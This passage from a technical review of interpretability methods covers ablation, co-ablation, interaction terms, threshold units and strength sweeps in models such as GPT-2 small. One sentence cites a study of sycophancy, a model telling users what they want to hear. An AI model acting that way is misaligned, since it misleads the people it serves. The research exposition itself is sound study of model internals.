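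The evidence from other behaviours and models is weaker. Across four groups of primary heads in GPT-2 small, the correlation between the growth score and the repair that freezing revealed in each head averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in 11 of 12 tests. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on copying repeated sequences. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads, then ten more chosen by the method being tested. The ten chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random heads in all eight models. Averaged over the model families, they did 6.7 times as much damage as random heads, but heads chosen by AtP\* on the intact model did 6.9 times as much, so the advantage on the indirect-object task didn't carry over to this comparison.

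### The limit in the five-input example

The five-input unit, which needs three of its inputs, shows how much the method depends on the primary set. The table shows the effect, on the clean run, of removing one more input after some are already gone:

| Inputs in the primary set | Inputs still on | Effect of removing one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.0000003 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.987 |
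| 3 | 2 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0000003 |

Suppose a unit needs three of its five inputs. Removing one input first exposes practically nothing. Removing two exposes each of the remaining three, because the unit is now just above its threshold. Removing three turns the unit off, so the last two inputs again look irrelevant. For a unit that needs k of n inputs, the primary set (the inputs removed first) must contain n − k of them. A wrong choice gives the same null result as a set of irrelevant components.

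In the indirect-object circuit, the primary set can be less complete. Using a single name mover as the primary set already gives an AUC of 0.94, and removing more name movers makes the backups respond more.

One could rank components by the ratio of the two effects instead of the difference. On the indirect-object circuit, this raised the AUC to 0.984. In the five-input unit, removing one input makes the effect of removing another about 22,000 times larger. A ratio would detect this change even though the resulting effect is only 0.007. But the ratio divides by a number close to zero. With 16-bit rounding, the original effect would be exactly zero, and small numerical errors in irrelevant components could also produce large ratios. Gong and colleagues use the difference by default, partly for this reason.

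The freezing test also gives a different result here. Backup heads change their output when the name movers are removed, but the remaining inputs to the five-input unit stay at 1, so freezing them changes nothing. If a component's ablation effect grows but freezing it has no effect, a saturated downstream unit is a more likely explanation than a backup that has switched on.

### Choosing a primary set without prior knowledge

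Gong and colleagues treat choosing the primary set as a separate problem. Their experiments suggest starting with a small set, since one correct head was enough but unrelated heads made the results worse. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

A head with a large direct effect or a large gradient but a small ablation effect is a good candidate to remove first, because something may be making up for its loss. Ye's sorting models had heads with large gradients and small ablation effects that did far more damage when ablated together. Denoising can also suggest where to start, since it finds the inputs to what Chen and colleagues call OR gates. Integrated gradients with enough steps find the inputs to a saturated three-of-five unit, which all of these other measures miss.

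Another approach looks for groups of components before knowing what they do. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, recorded whether each head's attention was more concentrated than usual on each prompt, then grouped heads whose records were related. Xu removed one group per test and compared the damage with that from removing five random sets of the same size. In two models with about a billion parameters, removing the groups did more damage than removing the random sets. One of these tests is weak evidence, because the model got only 1% of the examples right before the ablation. In a third model, which routes each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, removing the group improved the predictions. Heads that are active together therefore don't necessarily produce a behaviour together. The method also relies on prior knowledge, since Xu used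 known head roles to choose among the groupings.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups heads using only the model's weights. Ablating one such group, with and without its five known induction heads, revealed redundant heads that single-head tests had missed. For conditional co-ablation, it is better to draw smaller primary sets from a group like this than to use the whole group as the primary set. In the example unit, removing all five inputs would turn the unit off and leave no backup inputs to find.

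A shortlist makes it practical to search for the right primary set. Suppose the five inputs are heads in GPT-2 small, and a researcher has a shortlist of 15 heads that includes all five. If the researcher tries every pair as the primary set and tests the other 13 heads each time, the search covers 455 different triples, compared with 487,344 for the whole model.

A sequential search is cheaper still:

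1. Remove the shortlisted heads one after another, without restoring any, until the output drops. This happens when the third real input goes, after 13 removals at most.
2. Restore each removed head in turn, removing it again before trying the next. Only the three real inputs bring the output back.
3. Use any two of these three as the primary set and test all the other heads. This exposes the remaining inputs, including any that were missing from the shortlist.

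In a real model the drop may be less clear, because removing a dozen heads can also damage other computations that the behaviour depends on. Restoring a head may then bring back only part of the output. Several primary sets may be worth trying.

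## Patching several components together to measure interactions

In the five-input unit, removing some inputs first exposes the effects of the others only if the researcher removes exactly two. A more general approach is to patch components separately and together, then calculate the interaction by subtracting the sum of the separate effects from the joint effect.

### Four runs for one component

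Noising and denoising each compare two runs of the network. Together they use four, which cross two states of a component M with two states of the rest of the network:

| | Rest of the network clean | Rest of the network corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| M clean | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| M corrupted | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) |

Within each column, subtracting the lower entry from the upper one gives the effect of M. The left column gives the noising effect and the right column the denoising effect. The interaction is the difference between them:

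interaction = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))] − [Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)]

Therefore:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues take their names for these quantities from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes it takes. They call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, and prove that it measures only what passes through the component. The noising effect, or natural indirect effect, also includes the interaction. (Some statisticians use "natural" for the denoising effect instead.) What remains of the total change is the pure direct effect, which comes from switching everything except the component:

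Y(a) − Y(a′) = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

For one input to a simple unit, the values are:

| Unit | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND of two inputs | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR of two inputs | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Three of five inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the smooth version of the five-input unit, the noising and denoising effects are both 0.0000003. The interaction is exactly zero because the unit's response curve is symmetric around 2.5. The pure direct effect is 0.9999997, so the calculation attributes almost the whole change to the other four inputs. The same happens for each of the five inputs, so a component with zero interaction may still matter.

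If the clean prompt turns on only three inputs, the effect of noising each one comes almost entirely from interactions, as it does for an input to an AND gate.

### Why the interaction depends on the prompts

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on how much the component and the rest of the network change between the two prompts, and on how sharply the later computation curves between the four runs. If a single number describes each change, then

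interaction = (change in component) × (change in the rest) × (average curvature)

The interaction is zero if the later computation is linear, or if it only adds the two changes. Replacing the average curvature with the maximum gives an upper bound on the size of the interaction.

In the five-input unit, the component changes by 1 and the rest by 4. The curvature reaches 9.6, so the bound on the interaction is about 38. But the response curves upwards below 2.5 and downwards above it, and these curvatures cancel when averaged. A small interaction therefore doesn't show that the response is nearly linear.

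The bound helps explain why noising and denoising ranked heads almost identically on the grammar task, where the prompts differed by one word, but not on other tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.919 when the corrupted prompts swapped the two names, but 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. The correlation was 0.603 on a gender-bias task and 0.513 on the task about the years of a war. In GPT-2 medium, the IOI correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

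Choosing more similar prompts makes the rankings agree, but it can also hide components. With swapped names, both prompts still repeat a name, so the heads that detect the repetition behave almost the same on both. Noising would then rank all four induction heads outside the top 26, including one that ranks second when the names are unrelated.

Researchers often test circuit-search methods on small transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into weights. Of 129 such networks, 99 had an interaction below 0.00001 for every component and prompt pair. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most effects add. A method that finds every component in these networks may still fail on a trained model, where interactions are larger.

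### What the signs show in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names. The table shows one head from each of several groups, numbered by layer and then by head. The effects are changes in the logit difference:

| Head | Role | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +0.294 | +2.575 | −2.281 |
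| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.113 | +0.481 | −0.368 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +1.082 | +0.020 | +1.062 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | +1.214 | −0.021 | +1.236 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising. Its clean output contains the right name and raises that name's score even when the rest of the network is corrupted, but removing it from the clean run lowers that score only slightly. Induction head 5.5 shows the opposite pattern, because its output helps only if later heads use it to choose between the names.

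These figures are averages, and the effects varied a lot across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than its average.

The sign of an interaction also doesn't identify the components involved. A negative interaction suggests that a backup head duplicates the name movers, so the head's effect should grow when they are noised. But for three of the four backups that behave most like name movers, noising the name movers changed the head's effect by at most 0.02. Head 10.2 has a small interaction of −0.07, yet its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were noised. Researchers have to patch components together to find out which ones depend on each other.

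### Interactions among pairs and larger sets

For two components, the interaction term is the joint noising effect minus the two separate effects. For three, the researcher also subtracts the terms for the three pairs. In general:

joint effect of a set = sum of the separate noising effects + sum of the interaction terms for every subset of two or more

The signs for AND and OR are the reverse of those in the four-run calculation. Noising both inputs of an OR gate has an effect of 1, while noising either alone has none, so the pair term is +1. Noising one input of an AND gate has an effect of 1, the same as noising both, so the pair term is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

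GPT-2 small has a positive pair term in its early MLP layers on the task about years. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The pair term is the difference of 0.216 between the joint drop and the sum of the separate drops. In the IOI circuit, by contrast, all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a head that helps detect the repeated name had negative pair terms. We would expect this if the S-inhibition heads pass on what the earlier heads find.

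A positive pair term doesn't always mean that two components duplicate each other. Negative name mover 10.7 normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but only by 0.62 once S-inhibition head 8.6 is noised. This reduction in 10.7's negative effect makes the pair term +0.63.

Interactions can also make a larger ablation less damaging than a smaller one. Noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising all the heads did less damage than noising the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Noising the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already noised. These heads therefore help the model when the circuit works and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit doesn't. A faithfulness test measures only the first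 effect, because it leaves the circuit intact.

Using conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their backups together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. They report that the effects were approximately additive for a random set of heads of the same size, so this interaction doesn't arise in just any group of heads.

In the five-input unit, the interaction first becomes clear in sets of three:

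| Inputs in the set | Number of such sets | Joint noising effect | Interaction term | Term for a perfectly sharp threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0000003 | none | none |
| 2 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.993 | 0.973 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.000 | −2.933 | −3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.000 | 5.866 | 6 |

The large terms for four and five inputs don't indicate additional mechanisms. A set of four inputs contains four triples, whose terms add up to 4 for a sharp threshold. But noising all four inputs can lower the output by only 1, so the four-way term must be −3. The smallest set with a clearly nonzero term is more informative. Its size is n − k + 1, the number of inputs that must be noised to switch the unit off.

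### When pairs show nothing

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for a unit that computes the XOR of three inputs, so the unit is on when an odd number of them are on. If the third input is random, knowing the other two doesn't help predict the output. Some standard pair scores are therefore zero for every pair. Others divide the three-way effect among the pairs, which gives each pair a score of +1/4 or −1/4 even though no two inputs interact on their own.

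They propose measuring how much a component improves the output in every possible context, meaning every choice of which other components are present. Each component then gets three values:

- **uniqueness** = its smallest gain in any context
- **redundancy** = its gain when no other component is present − its smallest gain
- **synergy** = its largest gain in any context − its gain when no other component is present

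In the five-input unit, adding an input changes the output by 0.987 when exactly two others are on, and by 0.007 or less otherwise. Each input therefore has almost no uniqueness or redundancy and a synergy of about 0.99. This profile shows that every input matters, which the single and pair effects do not show.

Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to ten heads of the IOI circuit, running all 1,024 combinations of present and ablated heads. Previous token head 4.11 had a gain of −0.02 by itself but +0.44 in its best context. For name mover 10.0, the corresponding gains were −0.24 and +0.78. Pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head had a high average synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of only 0.003, which fits Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that these groups depend on each other.

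### What single patches cannot distinguish

Researchers often reuse the effect of a single patch when they explain a circuit. If patching head B changes the logit difference by 0.5, they may assume that B would still contribute 0.5 after an earlier head, A, has changed. Kadu and colleagues examine when an experiment can test this assumption. They look at which internal states the experiment reaches before they consider the outputs.

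Suppose that A and B both have an output of 0 on the clean prompt, and that B copies A unless the experimenter patches B. Here are two possible accounts of how the logit difference depends on their outputs, a and b:

- account 1: a + b
- account 2: a + b + a(b − a)

| Intervention | a | b | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A to 1, B recomputes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
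| Patch A to 1, hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch A to 1 and B to 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Patching A alone always leaves b equal to a, and patching B alone always leaves a at 0. The extra term in account 2 is zero in both cases, so the accounts can't be distinguished by patching one head at a time, but they can be by changing both heads independently.

The connection between A and B determines which differences can stay hidden. If B responds linearly to A, as here, a difference as simple as a product of two terms can stay hidden. If the connection is a normalisation step, the line becomes a curve, and only polynomials of degree 5 or higher can be zero at every state the patches reach. For the softmax and gated connections that Kadu and colleagues analysed, no polynomial difference can stay hidden. These results assume an idealised connection and a continuous range of replacement values.

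With straight-line connections, the share that single patches leave undetermined grows with the number of components. Suppose the possible accounts are all polynomials of degree 3 or lower. With two components, such a polynomial has 10 coefficients and single patches supply only 7 independent constraints, so 3 of the 10 dimensions (30.0%) are undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, so 40 of the 56 dimensions (71.4%) are undetermined.

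Real connections are less exact. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, the recomputed values scattered around the line enough for single patches to distinguish all the cubic accounts in principle. But single patches gave weak evidence. In 171 runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when the experimenters patched both components than when they patched one. A cubic also can't closely follow a sharp threshold, so distinguishing cubic accounts wouldn't be enough to identify a unit like the five-input example.

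### The four-point test

Kadu and colleagues' direct test of whether B's effect carries over uses four runs. Each replaces A's output or leaves it clean, and does the same for B:

change in B's effect = Y(both replaced) − Y(only A replaced) − Y(only B replaced) + Y(both clean)

When replacing only component A, the experimenter holds component B at its clean output, whereas an ordinary patch on A would let B recompute. The measured interaction is zero if B has the same effect whether or not A has changed.

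One experiment tested pairs of an S-inhibition head and a name mover in GPT-2 small, with 256 joint settings for each pair and prompt. In the median case, the root-mean-square change in the name mover's effect across settings was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the effect's typical size. The largest change at any single setting was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change in all eight sentence templates. A comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of their effects were too close to numerical noise.

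In this case, reusing the effect of a single patch would have been nearly right, but there was no way to tell from the single patches alone. A cubic model fitted to the single-patch data predicted the four-point results with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no change.

The result is compatible with the interaction of −2.281 for name mover 9.9, which was measured between that head and the rest of the network, not between it and one S-inhibition head. The result doesn't show whether S-inhibition heads change what a name mover copies, because the experimenters fixed the name mover's output. Because the test covers only pairs, a threshold that needs changes in three heads could also pass it. Any two inputs of the five-input unit pass it, with a result of at most 0.007 when the other three are on.

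### How many combinations to test

Measuring every interaction term for n components takes 2ⁿ runs per prompt pair, which is 1,024 runs for ten components and 1,048,576 for twenty. If a unit needs 10 of its 20 inputs, noising any 10 or fewer of them leaves the output unchanged. The smallest sets that change the output have 11 inputs, and there are 167,960 such sets.

Once the researcher knows the 20 inputs, any one of these sets is enough to reveal the threshold, but the sets are hard to find in a larger network. If the 20 inputs were heads in GPT-2 small, the researcher would have about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of 11 heads to choose from, and only about one in 56 billion would switch the unit off.

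Random ablations can reduce the number of runs needed. If each input of the five-input unit is on half the time, exactly two of the other four inputs are on in 6 of 16 cases. Turning an input on changes the output only in those cases, so it raises the output by 0.375 on average, and comparing the random runs with and without that input reveals its effect. For an input to the 10-of-20 unit, the average is about 0.18.

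However, the measured effect depends on the proportion of inputs left on. If a unit needs only 3 of 20 inputs, leaving half of them on almost always keeps it on, so the average effect of an input is about 0.0003. Leaving 15% on raises the average effect to 0.24. A researcher who doesn't know the threshold would have to try several proportions, preferably on a shortlist of components.

Some methods learn interactions from a sample of ablations instead of running every combination. *ProxySPEX* (2025) used such a method to choose which attention heads to keep in Llama 3.1 8B on history questions. The pruned models were more accurate than models pruned with a method that considers only each head's separate effect. Interactions accounted for more of the learned structure in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

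### How often larger interactions occur

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* provides rare evidence on three-way ablations. It ablated every combination within each of eight triples of learned features in Geneformer, using 200 cells. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects for only 7 of 5,000 affected downstream features (0.14%) and was smaller than the sum for 94.1%.

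The study concludes that the model has no gates that require several features at once. This doesn't follow, because an AND gate would also produce a joint effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects. In a three-input AND gate, removing any one input has the same effect as removing all three, so the joint effect is one third of the sum. The result is better evidence against OR gates and units like the three-of-five example, whose joint effects exceed the sum.

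Even then, it applies only to the triples tested. Layer 5 alone has 4,065 active features, which form about 11 billion triples. Seven of the eight tested triples came from a single biological pathway, but the inputs to a threshold may come from several pathways. The one triple that crossed pathways produced four of the seven exceptions. Testing triples also can't reveal a unit that needs three of six inputs, because the unit stays on when any three are removed.

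Evidence from other models is mixed. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ablated all 15 pairs of six heads in a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. In the pair with the strongest interaction, ablating both heads lowered the score by 0.73, while their separate effects summed to 2.24. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), however, reports a cluster of three synergistic heads in a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. None of these studies sampled combinations widely enough to estimate how common threshold mechanisms are.

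### Requiring every subset to work

A researcher can require many combinations of components to work during the search for a circuit, instead of testing combinations afterward. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) do this with a network's weights in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, each of which detects one pattern in the activations and writes one pattern in response. A second network predicts which parts matter at each position in the text. Training keeps the number of important parts small while requiring every subset that contains all the important parts to reproduce the model's output.

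This is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an ordinary test could allow discarding them. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so the stricter test requires keeping both.

Checking every subset would take too many runs, so training uses some random ablations and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. The search uses gradient ascent to adjust how strongly to ablate each unimportant part.

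Suppose each input to the five-input unit arrives through its own part. When all the inputs are on, ablating one part at a time would make all five look unimportant. The subset requirement prevents this mistake, because ablating three parts together switches the unit off. But any three parts are enough to keep the unit on, so the method can still omit two real inputs on that prompt, as pruning does. Prompts with only three inputs on may reveal the omitted inputs, since all three active inputs are then necessary.

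Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position. In one example, the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Ablating one part lowered this to 0.158, ablating another lowered it to 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. The effects are nearly additive in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where the separate falls of 1.86 and 1.32 sum to 3.18 and the joint fall is 3.22. The parts appear to interact when the effects are measured in probability, where the joint fall of 0.50 is smaller than the sum of the separate falls, 0.69, because a probability cannot fall below zero.

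The decomposition didn't fully meet its requirement. A search for damaging ablations among the supposedly unimportant parts raised the KL divergence from the original model to 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of these parts still matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a strong enough search can combine random interference from unused parts to break even a good explanation. They leave open how much robustness is enough.

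## Varying the strength of an intervention to locate a threshold

Most of the experiments so far replace a component's output completely or not at all. In a strength sweep, researchers replace it gradually and measure the result at each step. If the results are plotted against the strength of the intervention, a proportional response appears as a straight line, and a threshold appears as a sudden change between two flat stretches.

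### Running and fitting a sweep

Let t be the strength of the intervention:

inserted value = clean value + t × (corrupted value − clean value)

A strength of 0 leaves the clean run as it is, a strength of 1 is an ordinary noising patch, and higher strengths overshoot the corrupted value. The researcher runs the network at several strengths, then fits both a straight line and a step-like curve to the results. For an output between 0 and 1, the step-like curve could be

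output = 1/(1+exp(b(t − c)))

where c is the strength at which the output has fallen halfway and b sets the steepness of the fall. The researcher then checks which curve better predicts the output at strengths held out of the fit.

Here are two sweeps of the five-input unit:

| Strength t | Value of each swept input | Output, all five swept | Output, one swept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
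| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

Sweeping all five inputs together reaches the threshold at half strength. One input alone would have to fall to −1.5 to reach it, which is outside its natural range of 0 to 1, so a sweep within that range shows only a flat line. Sweeping two inputs together reaches the threshold at a strength of 1.25, which is still outside the range, and sweeping three reaches it at 0.83, which is inside. A sweep within the natural range must therefore include at least three inputs to find the threshold, and it then also shows how far the clean run is from it.

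The choice of strengths also matters. At strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1, the outputs of the full sweep are 1, 0.5 and 0, which lie on a straight line. The mistake shows up only at the held-out strengths of 0.25 and 0.75, where the line predicts 0.75 and 0.25 but the unit gives 1.000 and 0.000. Even these five points don't determine how steep the step is, since nearly all the change happens between strengths of 0.4 and 0.6. It makes sense to start with widely spaced strengths and then add more where the output changes.

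Plotting the results before fitting anything also helps, because neither curve would fit a gate whose activity peaks at one strength and falls on either side of it.

### Every ablation has a strength

Ahmad and colleagues used sweeps to study self-repair. If a later component switches on to make up for an ablated one, it should stay at its resting level until the loss reaches a certain size. If it responds in proportion, it should change steadily from the start.

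Their prompts were pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they intervened on the core, the one or two neurons that carry about half of the model's verdict. They describe the strength of an intervention by how much of the core's signal remains:

λ = 1 − 2t

The signal is intact at λ = 1. At λ = 0, the neuron sits midway between its values on the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. At λ = −1 ("full inversion"), it has the value from the opposite statement.

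Standard ablations also have a strength on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Replacing the activation with the midpoint, 4, removes the signal (λ = 0). Replacing it with 0 gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its size, and λ = +2 on the false statement, which doubles the signal without reversing it.

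Mean ablation is close to λ = 0 on average if the prompts are balanced, but it can be far off for individual pairs, especially those whose two activations are similar. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation fell outside the range from λ = −1 to λ = +1 on 8% of prompt pairs for name mover 9.9 and on 40% for name mover 9.6.

To measure how a later neuron or other direction responds, Ahmad and colleagues nested one intervention inside another:

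1. Run the true statement with the core held at the chosen λ. Record the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one.
2. Run the false statement with the core held at the same λ, measured from that statement's own clean value. Record the later direction's activation.
3. Run the true statement again with the core held as in step 1, but give the later direction the activation recorded in step 2.
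4. Subtract the new margin from the one in step 1. The difference is the later direction's contribution at that λ.

They then repeated the steps with the two statements swapped. Both margins come from runs with the same intervention on the core, so the core's own effect on the margin cancels out.

### The proportional law of compensation

Ahmad and colleagues found that, between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contributions approximately followed a straight line:

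contribution = baseline + slope × λ

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 directions downstream of the core had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights, because they oppose the core's signal, but less as it weakens. The other 16 were relays, whose contribution rises and falls with the signal.

The figure of 68 is the number of directions that respond to the core, whether or not the response is linear, because the statistical test covered only the slope. To check the shape of the response, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested them, without refitting, at λ = 0.5 and −0.5 on the same 478 to 598 prompt pairs per model. The median error was at most 9% of each direction's range of responses, and the lines explained between 65% of the variance (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama). A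 sharp step at λ = 0 would have produced errors of 25%, as in the five-input unit.

Beyond full inversion, the responses flatten. The table shows a counterweight in Gemma 2 9B, with its contributions on true and false statements added together. The last column extends the published fit to higher strengths:

| λ | Strength t | Measured contribution | Contribution predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
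| 1 | 0 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| −1 | 1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| −3 | 2 | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| −5 | 3 | +3.8 | +6.8 |
| −7 | 4 | +3.9 | +9.7 |

In the unmodified model, this neuron pushes against the correct verdict. As the core's signal weakens and then reverses, the push shrinks to zero and then turns into support. By λ = −7, the linear prediction is more than twice the measured contribution. Only 10 of the 68 directions still followed their linear predictions past full inversion, so Ahmad and colleagues claim the linear relationship only for λ between −1 and 1.

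They repeated the experiment on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five were backup name movers. Negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

Two of the other heads had no measurable slope, and the last one, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response. When the experimenters controlled head 10.7 along with the core, the curve became nearly straight, and a line explained 97% of the variance instead of 41%. Head 11.10 had been responding to the core largely through head 10.7. A curved response can therefore come from an uncontrolled component between the core and the component being measured, and doesn't by itself show that the measured component has a threshold.

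Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is a proportional response already present in the intact model, not a switch that an ablation triggers. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes they audited. They note that this result doesn't carry over to deletions, because deleting a signal shrinks the residual stream and inverting it doesn't necessarily do so.

### What a straight line leaves open

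The held-out strengths lie between the fitted ones, so they test smoothness more than straightness. On the held-out points, straight segments joining neighbouring measurements had about a quarter of the fitted line's precision-weighted squared error, and a quadratic curve had about a sixth. The responses therefore bend slightly, but the bend barely changes the estimated slopes. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't favour a line over other smooth curves, and they didn't fit a step-like curve.

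A logistic curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so a response that is straight within the natural range and flat beyond it could be the middle and one end of such a curve. Since the sweep didn't go above λ = 1, it can't show whether there is a second flat stretch on the other side. The distinction may not matter for explaining what the model does on ordinary prompts, because the core's signal rarely leaves the range where a straight line fits, but it does matter for predicting the effect of a large intervention.

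The law also covers only the components that the experimenters intervened on. In two of the models with two core neurons, weak interventions on both neurons together affected the counterweights more than the sum of their separate effects, which the law for a single core signal doesn't predict. As in the five-input unit, a nearly straight or flat response to one input doesn't rule out a threshold that several inputs reach together.

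Gong and colleagues ran a coarser sweep, removing none, one, two, or all three of GPT-2 small's name movers. The backup heads' response grew with each removal, while the response of random heads stayed flat. This is evidence against a backup system that stays off until the last name mover is gone. But four points are too few to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve.

Their results are compatible with a proportional law. In their theoretical example, a dormant backup with activation b contributes (1 − q) × b, where q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is removed. If q can fall gradually between these values, the contribution grows linearly from zero. A backup can therefore be dormant and still respond proportionally, without a threshold.

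### Stable regions between prompts

Transitions are much sharper when experimenters move the whole residual stream. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last-token activations of two prompts after the first layer and inserted mixtures of them at 50 evenly spaced strengths. They measured how far each mixture moved the final layer's activations from those of the first prompt.

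For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped near the middle, and then stayed nearly constant again. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", which have similar likely continuations, the output changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues infer that activations fall into stable regions, within which small changes have little effect on the output.

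They repeated the sweep on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues had seen similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer's MLP changed sign while the output made one jump, so a stable region doesn't correspond to a single neuron's threshold. The sweep moves all the information at one position together, like the sweep of all five inputs in the example unit. It shows a sharp transition between two prompts but doesn't identify the components that produce it.

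These jumps are compatible with the nearly straight responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured. The sweeps by Ahmad and colleagues moved only one or two neurons, in later layers, and measured the contribution of one direction at a time. When Janiak and colleagues inserted the mixtures after the seventh layer instead of the first, the transition was already smoother, though still visible.

### Plateaus and basins

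Moving an activation in a straight line toward another changes its length as well as its direction. If the two are equally long and perpendicular, the halfway point is 0.71 times as long as either. Two studies from 2026 avoid this by rotating the activation while keeping its length fixed.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer and measured the response at the second-to-last layer. They took the median response over 30 short prompts and recorded the angle at which it first passed a chosen level. They first tried one level for all directions, but some directions were up to 70 times more sensitive than others, so they compared directions in pairs and set the level for each pair at half the smaller of their two maximum responses. Small rotations had little effect on the response, including in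 Gemma 2 9B, even though Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception.

The main question was whether a model is more sensitive to directions that represent a concept. Each concept direction was the average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, their formula gives

sin(angle for the mixture) = sin(angle for one direction) × 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

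If p is 2, the mixture needs the same rotation as either direction alone, so the model is no more sensitive to the two directions than to their mixtures. If each direction had a separate threshold, p would be infinite and the sine of the rotation angle would have to be 41% larger for the mixture. The estimate of p for concept directions was about 2.3 across six models, which makes the sine only about 5% larger. For random directions, it was about 2. The models therefore seem slightly more sensitive to concept directions than to their mixtures, but the difference is much smaller than separate thresholds would produce.

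Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, measured how fast the output of a block of layers changes as the input rotates. The output changes slowly within a flat region, which they call a basin, and quickly at the boundary between two basins. Similarly, the output of the five-input unit changes fastest when the sum passes 2.5.

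Pairs of activations from real text typically had a barrier of high speed between them, while pairs of artificial activations with matching statistics usually shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model, so the barriers aren't just a result of choosing two distant points.

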